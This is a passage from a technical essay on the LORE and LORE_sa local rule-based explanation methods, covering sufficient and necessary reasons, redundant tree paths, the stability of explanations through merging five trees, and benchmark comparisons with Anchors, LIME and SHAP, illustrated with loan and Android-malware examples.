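The factual rule is a sufficient condition for the tree's prediction, even if the tree imitates the black box poorly, but it is only an estimate of a sufficient condition for the black box's. In the 2022 paper's main comparison, LORE_sa's factual rules had a precision of 0.77 on the synthetic neighbours, averaged over datasets and black boxes. At that precision, the black box contradicts the rule for almost a quarter of the neighbours that the rule covers. However, the paper's ablation of the neighbour generator reported averages between 0.96 and 1.00 for the same method. The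 man can check that he satisfies all three conditions, but he cannot infer that the bank would refuse every other man who does.

Even for the tree, the path may not be the only rule that explains the decision. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call a set of a case's characteristics a sufficient reason if it guarantees the decision whatever the other features are and no smaller subset of it does. A decision can have many sufficient reasons. In one of their examples, a college admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of a previous application, high grades or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience. The exam and his previous application are one sufficient reason for admitting him, and the exam and his work experience are another.

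The loan refusal also has two. The factual rule gives one of them (age at most 25, male, income at most 900). The other is "male, income at most 900, no car". A man who meets these conditions reaches the first "deny" leaf if he is 25 or younger. If he is older, he reaches the leaf for people over 25 with an income of at most 1,500 and no car, which is also "deny". Darwiche and Hirth combine all the sufficient reasons into a complete reason, which here comes to:

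sex = male AND income ≤ 900 AND (age ≤ 25 OR car = no)

The factual rule omits the car because the tree never tests it on the man's path. Someone who reads only this rule could conclude that the car is irrelevant, but the complete reason shows that age and the car are interchangeable grounds for the refusal. Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions with exactly one sufficient reason. By that standard, it would be wrong to tell the man that the tree refused him because he is male, at most 25 and earns at most 900.

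The same formula also gives the counterfactuals. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, extend the theory to trees with numerical thresholds. They define necessary reasons, which correspond to the parts joined by "and" in the formula above, and show that these match what other researchers call contrastive explanations. Making one part false is enough to reverse the decision. Here, the decision would change if the man were instead a woman, earned more than 900, or were over 25 with a car.

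LORE returns the first two and leaves out the third because it involves two changes. Both changes are necessary, since a car would not help him at 22, and at 30 his income of 800 would not be enough without a car. LORE can therefore leave out a set in which every change is necessary, because it keeps only the sets with the fewest changes overall. For an applicant who can change neither his income nor his sex, the combination of age and car would be the useful one.

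Finding the fewest changes is also computationally much easier than finding the shortest factual rule. Darwiche and Ji give an algorithm that lists all the shortest necessary reasons in time that grows polynomially with the size of the output, whereas finding even one shortest sufficient reason is hard in general. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that each contrastive explanation for a tree comes from a single path to another class, so a program can find them all by going through the paths.

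### Conditions that a path does not need

Every condition in the man's factual rule is necessary to it, but this is not true of tree paths in general. Suppose a bank's model grants a loan to anyone who has a car or an income above 900, and a tree reproduces it exactly:

| Path | Decision |
|---|---|
| car = yes | grant |
| car = no, income > 900 | grant |
| car = no, income ≤ 900 | deny |

An applicant with no car and an income of 1,000 follows the second path, so the factual rule is "car = no and income > 900 → grant". The tree grants the loan to everyone with an income above 900, and the rule mentions the car only because the tree tests it first. An applicant who reads only the rule might worry that buying a car would put the loan at risk.

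This example restates, for loans, the smallest one in *On Explaining Decision Trees* by Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020). They call a path redundant if some of its conditions are unnecessary for its prediction. They found another redundant path in a tree trained on a textbook dataset about playing tennis. The path for a humid, overcast day includes both the humidity and the overcast sky, although the tree predicts "play" on every overcast day. Izza and colleagues' 2022 paper examines a published tree for predicting reoffending. The path for a 20-year-old with two prior offences includes a test on juvenile crimes that doesn't affect the prediction.

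A better tree-building algorithm cannot always prevent this. Suppose a bank grants a loan to anyone who meets at least one of ten yes-or-no criteria. Whichever criterion the tree tests first, a "yes" means the loan is granted, and a "no" means the tree must still test the other nine in the same way. The tree therefore has to contain a path with nine "no" answers followed by a "yes", although the final "yes" alone is enough to grant the loan. Izza and colleagues prove this for any number of criteria and any tree that reproduces the decisions exactly, so a path can be longer than necessary by an arbitrarily large factor.

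Redundancy is common in practice too. Izza and colleagues trained trees on a large collection of public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI, which aims for readable trees, and the older ITI. On average, 32.1% of the paths in Interpretable AI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's were redundant. With Interpretable AI, limited to six levels, the shares were 33% on Adult, 17% on COMPAS and 38% on German credit, three datasets that LORE's inventors also use. These figures come from global trees trained on real records, so they don't give the redundancy rate of LORE's local trees, which are often smaller.

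Removing the unnecessary conditions takes little computation. The algorithm takes each feature on the path in turn and lets it have any value. If the remaining conditions still rule out every path to another class, it drops the feature. Otherwise, it puts the feature back. In the small tree above, freeing the car leaves "income > 900", which is incompatible with the only "deny" path, so the algorithm drops the car. In the man's loan tree, freeing age would let him be over 25 with a car and be granted the loan, so age stays. For the trees from Interpretable AI, the procedure took 0.06 seconds per tree on average, whereas LORE_sa needs minutes for one explanation. The resulting rule has no superfluous conditions, but it may not be the shortest possible, because it can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries the features.

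Guidotti and colleagues cite Darwiche and Hirth, but explain in a footnote that they did not pursue minimal rules because LORE_sa's rules were already very small in their experiments. The average of about four conditions over all datasets and black boxes supports this, but rule length varied widely between datasets. On the FICO credit data, the rules had about 9.5 conditions, so removing any unnecessary ones would help a reader. On German credit, the average was 0.98, so some rules had no conditions. In those cases, the tree must have been a single leaf, which could not have provided a counterfactual rule either.

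The misleading rule about the car has only two conditions, so shortness doesn't answer the objection. A better defence would be that an unnecessary condition can keep a rule local. Dropping "car = no" extends the rule to car owners, who may be further from the case, and the tree may imitate the black box less accurately there. The shorter rule holds just as certainly for the tree but could have lower precision for the black box. For each case, one could measure the precision of both rules on the neighbours and print the shorter one when it is equally precise.

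### Fewest violated conditions is not the smallest change

LORE's counterfactual rules are minimal only in the number of conditions that the case violates. This count does not reflect how far a feature would have to change or how hard the change would be. For the man in the loan example, earning an extra 100 and changing sex each count as one violated condition.

Suppose an applicant with an income of 800 asks for a loan of 10,000, and the tree has two paths to a grant:

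| Path to "grant" | Changes needed | nf |
|---|---|---|
| amount > 9,500, income > 5,000 | income from 800 to over 5,000 | 1 |
| amount ≤ 9,500, income > 850 | income from 800 to over 850, amount from 10,000 to 9,500 | 2 |

LORE returns the first path and discards the second, even though most applicants would much rather borrow 500 less and raise their income by 50 than multiply their income by six. Declaring constraints wouldn't help, since they only state whether a feature may move in a given direction, and income can rise in both cases.

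An alternative would be to rank the paths by the distance between the case and each path's counterfactual instance. This would take little extra work, since LORE already has a distance function for generating neighbours. But someone would have to decide how much income is equivalent to a change of job, and no such scale fits every applicant. Guidotti and colleagues wrote in 2018 that one could extend their count with knowledge about the features. In the meantime, an interface could show a few of the discarded paths alongside the selected ones and let the applicant choose.

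In the 2022 experiments, a brute-force search found counterfactual instances at an average distance of 0.056 from the case, compared with 0.093 for LORE_sa. We would expect a gap because LORE_sa doesn't minimise distance, though a tree that misplaces the boundary could also contribute to it.

### Changes that the tree misses

The lowest count in the tree may also exceed the lowest count in the black box. Finding the smallest accurate tree is NP-hard, so C4.5 and CART build trees greedily, one split at a time. A feature that matters only in combination with another may look useless when the algorithm tests it alone, and the tree may never use it. The stopping rule can also end a branch before a small group of approved neighbours gets its own leaf.

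Suppose the bank's model approves a loan whenever the applicant's annual income exceeds the amount. An applicant with a monthly income of 800 earns 9,600 a year, so the model refuses a loan of 10,000. On a plot of income against amount, the boundary is a sloping line, which a tree can only approximate with horizontal and vertical steps. A small tree might split first on the amount at 9,500. If few neighbours above that amount are approved, that branch may become a "deny" leaf, and the tree may then split the other branch at a monthly income of 850. The only path to a grant would be "amount ≤ 9,500 and income > 850", and the applicant would fail both conditions.

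Either change alone would be enough for the black box. An income of 850 a month is 10,200 a year, which exceeds 10,000, and the present income of 9,600 a year already exceeds 9,500. LORE has correctly found that the tree requires at least two changes, but the black box requires only one.

LORE_sa's check on the counterfactual instance can't catch this error, because the instance includes both changes and the model approves it. The applicant is then told that both are needed. A simple addition would be to undo the changes one at a time and query the black box again after each. With two changes, this takes two more queries, compared with the tens of thousands that LORE_sa may already have used. It would remove superfluous changes from the instance, but it would not find a smaller change to a feature that the tree never tests.

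### Why the rules are not causal claims

Guidotti and colleagues write that the refusal in their loan example is due to the man's age, sex and income. This is imprecise as a statement about the tree, because the refusal has a second sufficient reason, and it would be wrong as a statement about lending. The rule describes which inputs lead to a refusal, and it could hold even if young men repaid their loans more reliably than anyone else. The bank's model may have learned the pattern from biased past decisions or from an accident of its data.

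The only causal claim a counterfactual rule can support is about the program. If the black box confirms the counterfactual instance, then entering 901 instead of 800 in the income field changes the output. It would also change the output if the man had lied about his income. The rule doesn't depend on whether he really earns the money, or on whether earning it would make him more likely to repay.

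The rule also treats everything else on the form as fixed, which is seldom true in practice. Suppose the man takes the advice, studies for four years and returns at 26 with an income of 1,200 and still no car. He is refused again, because the tree's threshold for people over 25 without a car is an income above 1,500. The original rule was correct, but it applied only up to the age of 25, and he passed that age while raising his income.

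Actionability constraints don't solve this problem, because they specify which features may change but not how a change in one feature affects another. To give advice about real actions, LORE would need a causal model to predict how studying changes age, income and savings together, and would then have to run the tree, or preferably the black box, on the predicted result. Guidotti and colleagues propose, as future work, including causal relationships when generating neighbours or fitting the tree. Either could make the rules more realistic, but an applicant planning several years ahead would also need to know that the bank will still be using the same model.

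## Stability and the merging of several trees

LORE generates its neighbours at random, so a second run on the same clerk produces a new neighbourhood, which may lead to a different tree and a different rule. If the first rule attributes the decision to the clerk's age and the second to the lack of a car, although neither the clerk nor the black box has changed, the clerk has little reason to trust either explanation. LORE_sa's main addition to LORE is a remedy for this problem, and the "s" in its name stands for "stable".

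Researchers use the word "stability" for three different comparisons:

| Comparison | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Same-case stability | the case and the black box | the random numbers in each run |
| Similar-case stability | the black box | the case, such as an income of 810 instead of 800 |
| Similar-model stability | the case | the black box, replaced by one that performs almost identically |

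Only differences between explanations from repeated runs on the same case and model are certainly due to the method. Two similar applicants may need different explanations if the decision boundary lies between them, and two equally accurate models may reject the same applicant for different reasons.

### Why a single tree is unstable

CART and C4.5 choose one split at a time, so a small change in the neighbours can alter the whole tree. Suppose a first split on age classifies 880 of 1,000 neighbours correctly, and a first split on car ownership classifies 875 correctly. In a simple random sample, a count of this size typically varies by about 10, so another sample of neighbours could easily put car ownership ahead. The tree would then split first on car ownership, and every split below that could change too.

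The rule can change even when both trees are right. The 22-year-old man in the previous section had two sufficient reasons for his refusal, and his factual rule gave the first (age at most 25, male, income at most 900). A tree that makes exactly the same decisions but first tests whether he has a car could give him the second (male, income at most 900, no car). Some of LORE's instability therefore comes from reporting only one of several sufficient reasons, and a more accurate tree would not remove it.

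Fixing the random seed would make the output repeatable, but it would only hide the instability, because another seed would have given a different and equally justified explanation.

### Merging five trees

Bagging is a standard way to stabilise decision trees. It trains many trees on different random samples and lets them vote. A vote produces a class but no path, and without a path there is no rule to print. Guidotti and colleagues therefore merge the trees themselves:

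1. Generate five neighbourhoods of about 1,000 synthetic cases each.
2. Label them with the black box and fit a CART tree to each one.
3. Merge the five trees recursively into a single tree.
4. Prune the merged tree by removing any internal node whose leaves all have the same class.
5. Compare the merged tree's class for the case with the black box's decision, and start again if they differ.

Restarts are rare, which Guidotti and colleagues attribute to starting the genetic search from copies of the case. The factual and counterfactual rules then come from the merged tree in the usual way.

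The merging follows a general scheme that Strecht, Mendes-Moreira and Soares applied to 730 trees in *Merging Decision Trees* (2014). Each tree predicted which students would fail one course at the University of Porto. Each leaf of a tree covers a region of cases. To merge two trees, the algorithm intersects every region of one tree with every region of the other and discards the empty intersections. If the trees assign different classes to an intersection, the algorithm has to choose one. One option in the paper is to keep the class of the region with the larger share of the training examples. Finally, the algorithm joins neighbouring regions that have the same class and differ in only one feature. The result can then be merged with the next tree.

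LORE_sa uses a newer algorithm that works branch by branch. For a branch such as "income at most 870", it reduces each of the five trees to the nodes compatible with that condition. It then merges the reduced trees to obtain the subtree below that branch, and repeats the process further down. Unlike the original CART trees, the merged tree can have more than two branches at a node. Guidotti and colleagues describe the merging as lossless, meaning that every input keeps the class that the five trees together would have given it.

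Suppose that each of the five trees has a single split on income, at 870, 890, 900, 905 and 940, and that the majority decides:

| Income | Trees that deny | Merged class |
|---|---|---|
| up to 870 | 5 | deny |
| 870 to 890 | 4 | deny |
| 890 to 900 | 3 | deny |
| 900 to 905 | 2 | grant |
| 905 to 940 | 1 | grant |
| over 940 | 0 | grant |

The merged boundary is at 900, the median of the five thresholds. It would still be at 900 if the last tree had split at 1,400 instead of 940, whereas an explanation from that tree alone would have given the clerk a target income of over 1,400. To print "income at most 900", the software also has to join the first three rows. Strecht and colleagues include such a step, but the pruning in LORE_sa, as described, only removes nodes whose leaves all have the same label. Taken literally, that description would leave all six branches in place, and the clerk's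 rule would be "income at most 870".

Merging could also produce a much larger tree. Five trees with seven leaves each can form up to 16,807 combinations of regions, although most will be empty. In practice, however, the factual rules got shorter.

Guidotti and colleagues also built a variant that avoids merging. It fits the same five trees, and each tree relabels its own neighbourhood with its predictions. The variant then pools the five neighbourhoods and fits one final tree to them. Comparing the two versions can show whether the stability comes from merging the trees or from using more neighbours.

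### The developers' tests

The first stability test came with the original, single-tree LORE. Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE and Anchors ten times on each case and compared the sets of features in the resulting rules. They used the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of features that two rules share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The man's two loan rules share sex and income and mention four features between them, so their coefficient is 2/4 = 0.5. These are the averages for two kinds of black box, a neural network and a support vector machine (SVM):

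| Dataset | Black box | LORE | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | neural network | .69 | .53 |
| German credit | SVM | .82 | .32 |
| COMPAS | neural network | .83 | .79 |
| COMPAS | SVM | .71 | .70 |
| Adult | neural network | .81 | .65 |
| Adult | SVM | .87 | .67 |

A coefficient of .82 is roughly the overlap between a rule with four features and another with the same four plus a fifth. At .32, two rules with four features each would share about two. LORE scored higher in every row, but the COMPAS results are close to a tie, since the scores of individual cases had standard deviations of .13 to .20.

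The 2022 paper measured instability instead, so lower scores are better. It turned each explanation into a list *e* of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every feature that appears in the rule or, for methods such as LIME, has a non-zero weight. The two measures are:

same-case instability(x) = max ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖, over all pairs from five runs on x

similar-case instability(x) = max ‖eᵢ − e‖ / ‖xᵢ − x‖, over the five cases xᵢ closest to x

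The double bars stand for Euclidean distance. With the features in the order age, sex, income and car, the man's two rules become (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1), which are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Each case's score comes from its worst pair, because the formula takes the maximum. Guidotti and colleagues normalise the cases and explanations before the calculation, so their averages cannot be read directly as a number of features. They also warn against comparing the two measures, because only the second divides by the distance between cases.

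The comparison included SHAP, a method by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee that uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. These are the averages over all datasets and black boxes:

| Method | Same-case instability | Similar-case instability |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | .651 | .174 |
| LORE | .259 | .123 |
| LIME | .159 | .787 |
| LORE_sa | .107 | .073 |
| Variant with pooled neighbourhoods | .107 | .083 |
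| SHAP | .017 | .608 |

LORE_sa improved on LORE in both columns, and the spread of the scores fell even more. LORE's same-case scores averaged .259 with a standard deviation of .847, while the standard deviation for LORE_sa was .081. LORE's standard deviation was more than three times its average, which suggests that it was fairly stable on most cases and very unstable on a few. The five trees seem to have helped mainly with those few.

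SHAP was the most stable method between runs on the same case but one of the less stable across similar cases. Its stability between runs also depends on the background data chosen by the experimenters, which SHAP compares with the case to explain a prediction. Guidotti and colleagues used a single background point, the most central case in the training set. They note that this can markedly limit the variation between runs, and that a different background could have led to different explanations.

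Two deterministic methods, MAPLE and BRL, have no same-case instability. Across similar cases, MAPLE, which fits local linear models with the help of random forests, had an instability of .651, and BRL, which uses a list of rules, had an instability of .889. The text of the 2022 paper states that MAPLE has lower instability than LORE_sa, but the paper's table shows the opposite for similar cases.

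LORE_sa and the variant with pooled neighbourhoods had equal same-case scores, so merging does not explain the improvement between runs. The improvement more likely comes from using five neighbourhoods instead of one. A useful further test would be to fit one ordinary tree to all 5,000 neighbours, using the black box's own labels. If that tree were just as stable, LORE_sa would need neither the merging nor the relabelling.

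Merging did change the rules in other ways:

| Measure on the neighbours | LORE | LORE_sa | Variant with pooled neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the factual rule | 4.9 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Coverage | .492 | .742 | .485 |
| Precision | .993 | .772 | .998 |
| Fidelity of the tree | .996 | .992 | .999 |

At face value, the merged tree gives shorter and broader rules that are wrong much more often. Cruder rules tend to be more stable. For example, a method that always gave income as the explanation would never change its answer. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that underfitting can produce low instability, but argue that it doesn't here, since local methods with random components are unlikely to give different cases the same explanation. Their precision figures leave some doubt about this. The variant was equally stable between runs and had almost perfect precision, so an auditor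 who cares more about accuracy than brevity might prefer it.

However, the figures in the LORE_sa column are hard to reconcile with each other. A rule that covers 74% of the neighbours and is wrong about 23% of those is wrong about roughly 17% of all neighbours. The tree makes the same errors, yet a fidelity of .992 means it is wrong about less than 1%. Multiplying averages over many cases gives only an approximate result, but the gap looks too large to be explained that way. The researchers may have computed the figures on different sets of neighbours.

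The size of the instability scores is also uncertain. In the paper's ablations, LORE_sa's similar-case instability was .35 on Adult, .19 on COMPAS and .80 on German credit, all far above the .073 in the main comparison. The experiments may have covered different cases or scaled the scores differently, so comparing methods within one table is safer than comparing them across tables.

In the ablations, replacing the genetic search with random neighbours made little difference to instability on Adult (.40) and COMPAS (.19), but raised it to 1.26 on German credit. The distance function mattered on some datasets, such as the FICO credit records, where instability was .07 with Euclidean distance and .27 with cosine distance.

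Guidotti and colleagues also chose the number of trees by experiment. They varied it and found that instability reached a local minimum at five. This suggests that averaging is not the whole explanation, since we would then expect more trees to reduce instability further, or at least not to increase it.

### Moved thresholds count as no change

All of these scores compare which features appear in an explanation and ignore the conditions on those features. Suppose one run gives the clerk the rule "income at most 900, deny" and the next gives "income at most 1,400, deny". Both rules mention only income, so their Jaccard coefficient is 1 and their distance is 0. The scores would be the same even if the inequality had changed direction. But the two rules give very different answers to the clerk, who wants to know how much more to earn.

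The same simplification can favour methods with long explanations. If LIME lists every feature in every run, its list of ones never changes, even if a weight goes from strongly positive to strongly negative. LIME's explanations had 9.7 features on average, and the Iris dataset has four features and the two wine datasets have eleven. Part of LIME's good same-case score may come from the length of its explanations.

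The developers' scores also use only the premise of the factual rule and leave out the counterfactual rules. These tests therefore don't measure how often a second run would give an applicant different advice.

A better measure would compare the cases that two rules cover. Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, include such a comparison in their definition of consistency between explanations. They divide the number of cases covered by both rules by the number covered by at least one. If 200 of 1,000 applicants earn at most 900 and 350 earn at most 1,400, the clerk's two rules would score 200/350, or about .57. The same calculation would work for counterfactual rules.

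### A test on Android malware

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) independently tested LORE in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* to find out whether security analysts could rely on explanations of why a classifier had flagged an Android app. They compared LORE with Anchors, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, a method that combines several local linear models.

Each app had 295 yes-or-no features, which recorded whether it used certain programming functions, permissions and system messages. The researchers took malicious apps from five collections of 1,260 to 9,133 apps, and harmless ones from Google Play. They trained classifiers to detect malware and to identify which family a malicious app belongs to. Most of the tests used random forests, which separated malware from harmless apps well (F-measures of .96 to .98).

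Their stability test concerned similar models. For each dataset, they trained random forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees and explained the same apps with each forest. They measured the overlap between two explanations with the Dice coefficient:

similarity = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

*A* and *B* are the sets of features in the two explanations. For methods that rank their features, the sets include only the most important ones. LIME and SHAP scored around .85. Anchors came third and LORE fourth, both below .6, and LEMNA came last with an average below .4. The scores were similar when all the forests had 100 trees and differed only in their random seeds. Tests with other kinds of classifier gave nearly the same ranking.

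A Dice score of .6 corresponds to a Jaccard coefficient of about .43, well below the .69 to .87 that LORE's developers measured. But the developers kept the black box fixed, while the malware study changed both the forest and the random neighbours. Fan and colleagues argue that their forests behaved alike, since the ten most informative features were nearly the same in each. However, two forests can rank features alike overall and still classify one app for different reasons.

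Fan and colleagues attribute LORE's poor results to the inherent instability of decision trees. They add that two independent runs gave considerably different results even with the same model and parameters, but they do not report a separate score for this. We therefore can't tell how much of LORE's low score is due to the forests and how much to its own randomness. LIME and SHAP were far more stable under the same changes of forest, so the forests are unlikely to be the only cause. Fan and colleagues also suggest that the tree may have contributed by ignoring correlations between features. With 295 features, a tree can often replace one with another that carries almost the same information.

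Short rules are at some disadvantage under this measure. LORE's rules had three or four features on average. Two rules with three features each score .67 if they differ in one feature, while two lists of ten features that differ in one score .9.

In one of the study's examples, an app from the GoldDream family, the rules from the four forests had an average similarity of only .186. The rule for the forest of 99 trees required that the app not use the function for sending text messages, and the rule for the forest of 100 trees required that it did. Fan and colleagues treat this as a conflict between similar models. But the app was the same both times, and a factual rule always holds for its own case, so at least one rule cannot be a correct output of LORE. The error may be a misprint, or it may come from a software fault that also lowered LORE's other scores.

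The study's second measure, robustness, concerns similar cases. It takes the average similarity between an app's explanation and those of other apps classified into the same family, and subtracts the average similarity to apps in other families. These are the averages for one dataset with 36 families:

| Method | Same family | Other families | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | .840 | .229 | .611 |
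| SHAP | .452 | .099 | .354 |
| Anchors | .340 | .069 | .271 |
| LORE | .242 | .089 | .154 |
| LEMNA | .179 | .035 | .144 |

LORE gave two apps from the "fakeinst" family rules with no features in common, while one of these rules had a similarity of .8 with the rule for an app from another family. This is a problem for an analyst who wants to learn what defines a family. It is weaker evidence that LORE is unstable under small changes, because two apps from one family can differ in many features, and the forest may recognise them by different ones. The developers' test, which uses the five nearest cases, is closer to what stability across similar cases usually means.

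A method could score well on both measures by ignoring the model. Fan and colleagues give the example of an edge detector, which highlights the same outlines in a picture whatever the classifier does. They therefore added a third measure, effectiveness, for which they reversed the features named in the explanation and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. LIME was the most effective method for both malware detection and family identification. LORE came second for detection, ahead of Anchors, but fell behind Anchors and SHAP for family identification.

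This test does not suit factual rules, because their conditions are meant to be sufficient for a decision, and reversing all of them may not reverse the decision. If we reverse all three conditions in the man's loan rule, we might get a 30-year-old woman with an income of 1,000 and no car. The loan tree refuses her too, although raising the man's income to 1,000 would alone have been enough to get him the loan. LORE's counterfactual rules specify what to change, but the study did not use them.

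Highly stable methods also disagreed with each other. The average overlap between the five methods' explanations of the same decision was below .3 on every dataset. LIME and SHAP were the two most stable methods in the study, but for one app that the classifier flagged as malware, LIME counted the permission to read text messages as evidence for that decision and SHAP counted it as evidence against. An analyst could get nearly the same answer from repeated runs of either method and still not know which one describes the classifier.

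The malware study used the single-tree LORE of 2018, two years before the publication of LORE_sa. Using five neighbourhoods might have reduced the instability caused by random neighbours, but it would not remove differences between the forests. LORE's developers did not test similar models in either paper.

### Later criticism

Bobek and Nalepa also report that rule-based methods, including LORE and Anchors, could give different explanations for the same case in consecutive runs, and they print five such explanations for one case. They were introducing a competing method, and they don't specify which version of LORE they ran. Their result therefore supports the general concern about random neighbours but can't show how well LORE_sa's remedy works.

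They connect the problem to what they call phantom branches, branches of the local tree that contain synthetic cases but no real ones. In their tests, the share of such branches grew with the number of features. Merging five trees should remove a phantom branch that appears in only one or two of them, because it loses the majority vote. It would not remove one that appears in most of the trees, as could happen if every neighbourhood contained the same kind of impossible applicant.

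Bobek and Nalepa prefer to build the neighbourhood mostly from real cases, which they select deterministically. This removes one source of variation between runs, but it requires a dataset of them, which LORE's inventors assume may not be available.

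## Benchmark comparisons with Anchors and LIME

An explanation can be perfectly stable and still describe the black box inaccurately, so LORE's developers also compared their method with LIME and Anchors on fidelity, precision and coverage, and later on rule length and running time. Anchors is more similar to LORE than LIME is because it also explains a decision with a rule, though it finds the rule differently.

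### How each method finds a rule

LORE fits a tree to the whole neighbourhood and then finds the path that the clerk's record follows, so the rule is only as precise as the leaf where that path ends.

Anchors searches for the clerk's rule directly and fixes the precision in advance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, gives a requirement for a rule *A* that amounts to this, with τ as the required precision:

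P(b(z) = b(x) | z satisfies A) ≥ τ

Anchors draws the altered cases *z* from a distribution closely related to LIME's. It keeps adding conditions until the rule reaches the precision threshold τ, so a difficult case leads to a longer and narrower rule rather than a less precise one. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up Anchors by reusing earlier rules. On a sentiment task, the faster version had nearly the same precision as the original because both continue until they reach τ, but average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and average rule length rose from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions.

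Guidotti and colleagues count the precision threshold as a weakness of Anchors because the user has to choose it. But it also lets an auditor who needs 99% precision specify that level in advance, whereas a LORE user can only check the precision afterwards.

State and colleagues varied the threshold on 100 test cases. Raising it lowered the coverage of the anchors but increased the coverage of the rules that REASONX extracted from a surrogate tree. The REASONX rules were more precise and more general on average, and the anchors were shorter. However, Anchors returned a rule for every case, while REASONX returns none if the tree's confidence is below the threshold. A higher threshold therefore removes more of the difficult cases from REASONX's results, which may explain part of its advantage.

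The methods also handle continuous features differently. Anchors needs them divided into ranges before the search starts. If the ranges for income are 0 to 500, 500 to 1,000 and over 1,000, no anchor can have a limit at 900, even if the black box's decision changes there. A tree chooses its thresholds from the neighbours, so it can place a split close to 900.

An anchor always gives the case the same class as the black box, because the search looks for rules that preserve that decision. LORE's tree can give it a different class, but the tree's other paths supply counterfactual rules. Guidotti and colleagues see no clear way to extend Anchors to produce such rules.

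### Two rules for one credit applicant

The German credit case from the first section shows these differences. The black box put the applicant in class 0.

| Explanation | Conditions for class 0 | Changes that lead to class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| LORE, 2018 | amount > 836, owns home, no other debtors, critical account | amount ≤ 836, or credit history "all paid back" |
| LORE, journal version | amount > 836, no other debtors, critical account | the same two |
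| Anchors | critical account, duration of 0 to 18 months | none given |

The threshold of 836 comes from the fitted tree, whereas 18 months is the edge of a range set beforehand. Guidotti and colleagues don't explain why home ownership is missing from the journal version. The condition may have been unnecessary, or they may have printed the result of another run.

The two methods also make conflicting predictions if the applicant asks for 800 and changes nothing else. The critical account and the duration still satisfy the anchor, which predicts class 0 with an estimated precision of at least 95%, while LORE's first counterfactual rule predicts class 1. Both explanations could be sound if small loans are among the exceptions that the anchor allows. A single query to the black box would show which prediction is right for this application, but Guidotti and colleagues do not report one.

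### The 2018 experiments

Guidotti and colleagues first tested LORE on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit datasets with three kinds of black box. They compared it with LIME by hit rate, which is how often each surrogate agreed with the black box on the case being explained. They tried LIME with two to ten features and kept its best score, which favours LIME.

| Black box | German: LORE | German: LIME | COMPAS: LORE | COMPAS: LIME | Adult: LORE | Adult: LIME |
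|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | .925 | .880 | .941 | .826 | .901 | .824 |
| Neural network | .980 | 1.00 | .987 | .902 | .918 | .998 |
| SVM | 1.00 | .966 | .997 | .900 | .985 | .987 |

LORE scored higher than LIME in six of the nine comparisons. LIME scored higher for the neural network on German credit and for both the neural network and the SVM on Adult, but its lead was large only for the neural network on Adult. LIME did worst on random forests. A forest's boundary consists of steps parallel to the axes, which a tree can probably fit better than a linear model can.

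A high hit rate is only weak evidence that a surrogate is good, since it can classify the case being explained correctly and still misclassify every case nearby. Guidotti and colleagues also plotted fidelity, where LORE scored higher than LIME and varied less. They attribute this to LORE's genetic search, which produced dense neighbourhoods, while LIME's neighbours could be far apart, with few close to the case.

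The journal version reports the same hit rates to three decimal places but describes a different set-up, with 30% of the data held out instead of 20% and a crossover probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5, so it is unclear which set-up produced them.

The same experiments compared LORE's local trees with a single global tree fitted to all the test cases:

| Dataset | Tree | Hit rate | Fidelity | Fidelity under the factual rule | Depth |
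|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | local | .942 | .992 | .937 | 4.7 |
| | global | .902 | .935 | .857 | 12.0 |
| German credit | local | .925 | .988 | .920 | 5.0 |
| | global | .880 | .571 | .824 | 6.0 |

The global tree's fidelity of .571 on German credit is low mostly because Guidotti and colleagues measured fidelity with the F1 score, which concentrates on one class. The score is twice the number of cases that both models put in that class, divided by the sum of the numbers that each model puts there. Suppose the black box and the tree each put 28 of 200 applicants in the rarer class, and 16 applicants are in both groups. The F1 score is then 32/56, or .571, although the two models agree on 176 applicants (88%).

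This matches the global tree's hit rate of .880, which was measured on the same test cases. A neighbourhood with equal numbers of each class would not lower the F1 score in this way. Hit rates are a fairer comparison, and the local trees' hit rates are four or five percentage points higher on these two datasets.

Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with Anchors on precision and coverage. In 2018, they described the two methods' precision as very similar. In the journal version, they conceded that Anchors is more precise, but said that this precision comes with less generality and stability. LORE had consistently better coverage, which they measured on the real cases they were explaining.

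The coverage comparison is fair because it uses the same real cases for both methods, but a rule can score well on coverage alone by being too broad. Guidotti and colleagues measured precision on synthetic neighbours, though they could have checked how often the black box's prediction matched each rule's on the real cases the rule covered.

### The 2022 experiments

The evaluation of LORE_sa was much larger. It covered ten tabular datasets with 4 to 23 features, and four kinds of black box (a random forest, an SVM, a neural network and a deep neural network). These are the averages over all of them:

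| Method | Fidelity | Conditions or features | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | .912 | 4.95 | .284 | .912 |
| BRL | .869 | 2.00 | .344 | .732 |
| LORE | .996 | 4.92 | .492 | .993 |
| LORE_sa | .992 | 3.99 | .742 | .772 |
| LIME | .904 | 9.73 | n/a | n/a |
| MAPLE | .949 | 29.01 | n/a | n/a |

The original LORE beat Anchors on both coverage and precision. LORE_sa had by far the widest coverage but was less precise than Anchors, so Guidotti and colleagues' table contradicts their claim that all their versions of LORE surpass Anchors on both measures.

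Their statement would better fit the appendix ablation, where LORE_sa's average precision was .96 or higher, though its rules were also much narrower. The paper doesn't explain the difference in precision, so neither figure is a safe estimate of how precise a new LORE_sa rule will be.

The fidelity column mixes two kinds of score. LORE's fidelity score covers the whole tree. Anchors has no surrogate that classifies cases outside its rule, and its fidelity in the table is identical to its precision, including the standard deviation.

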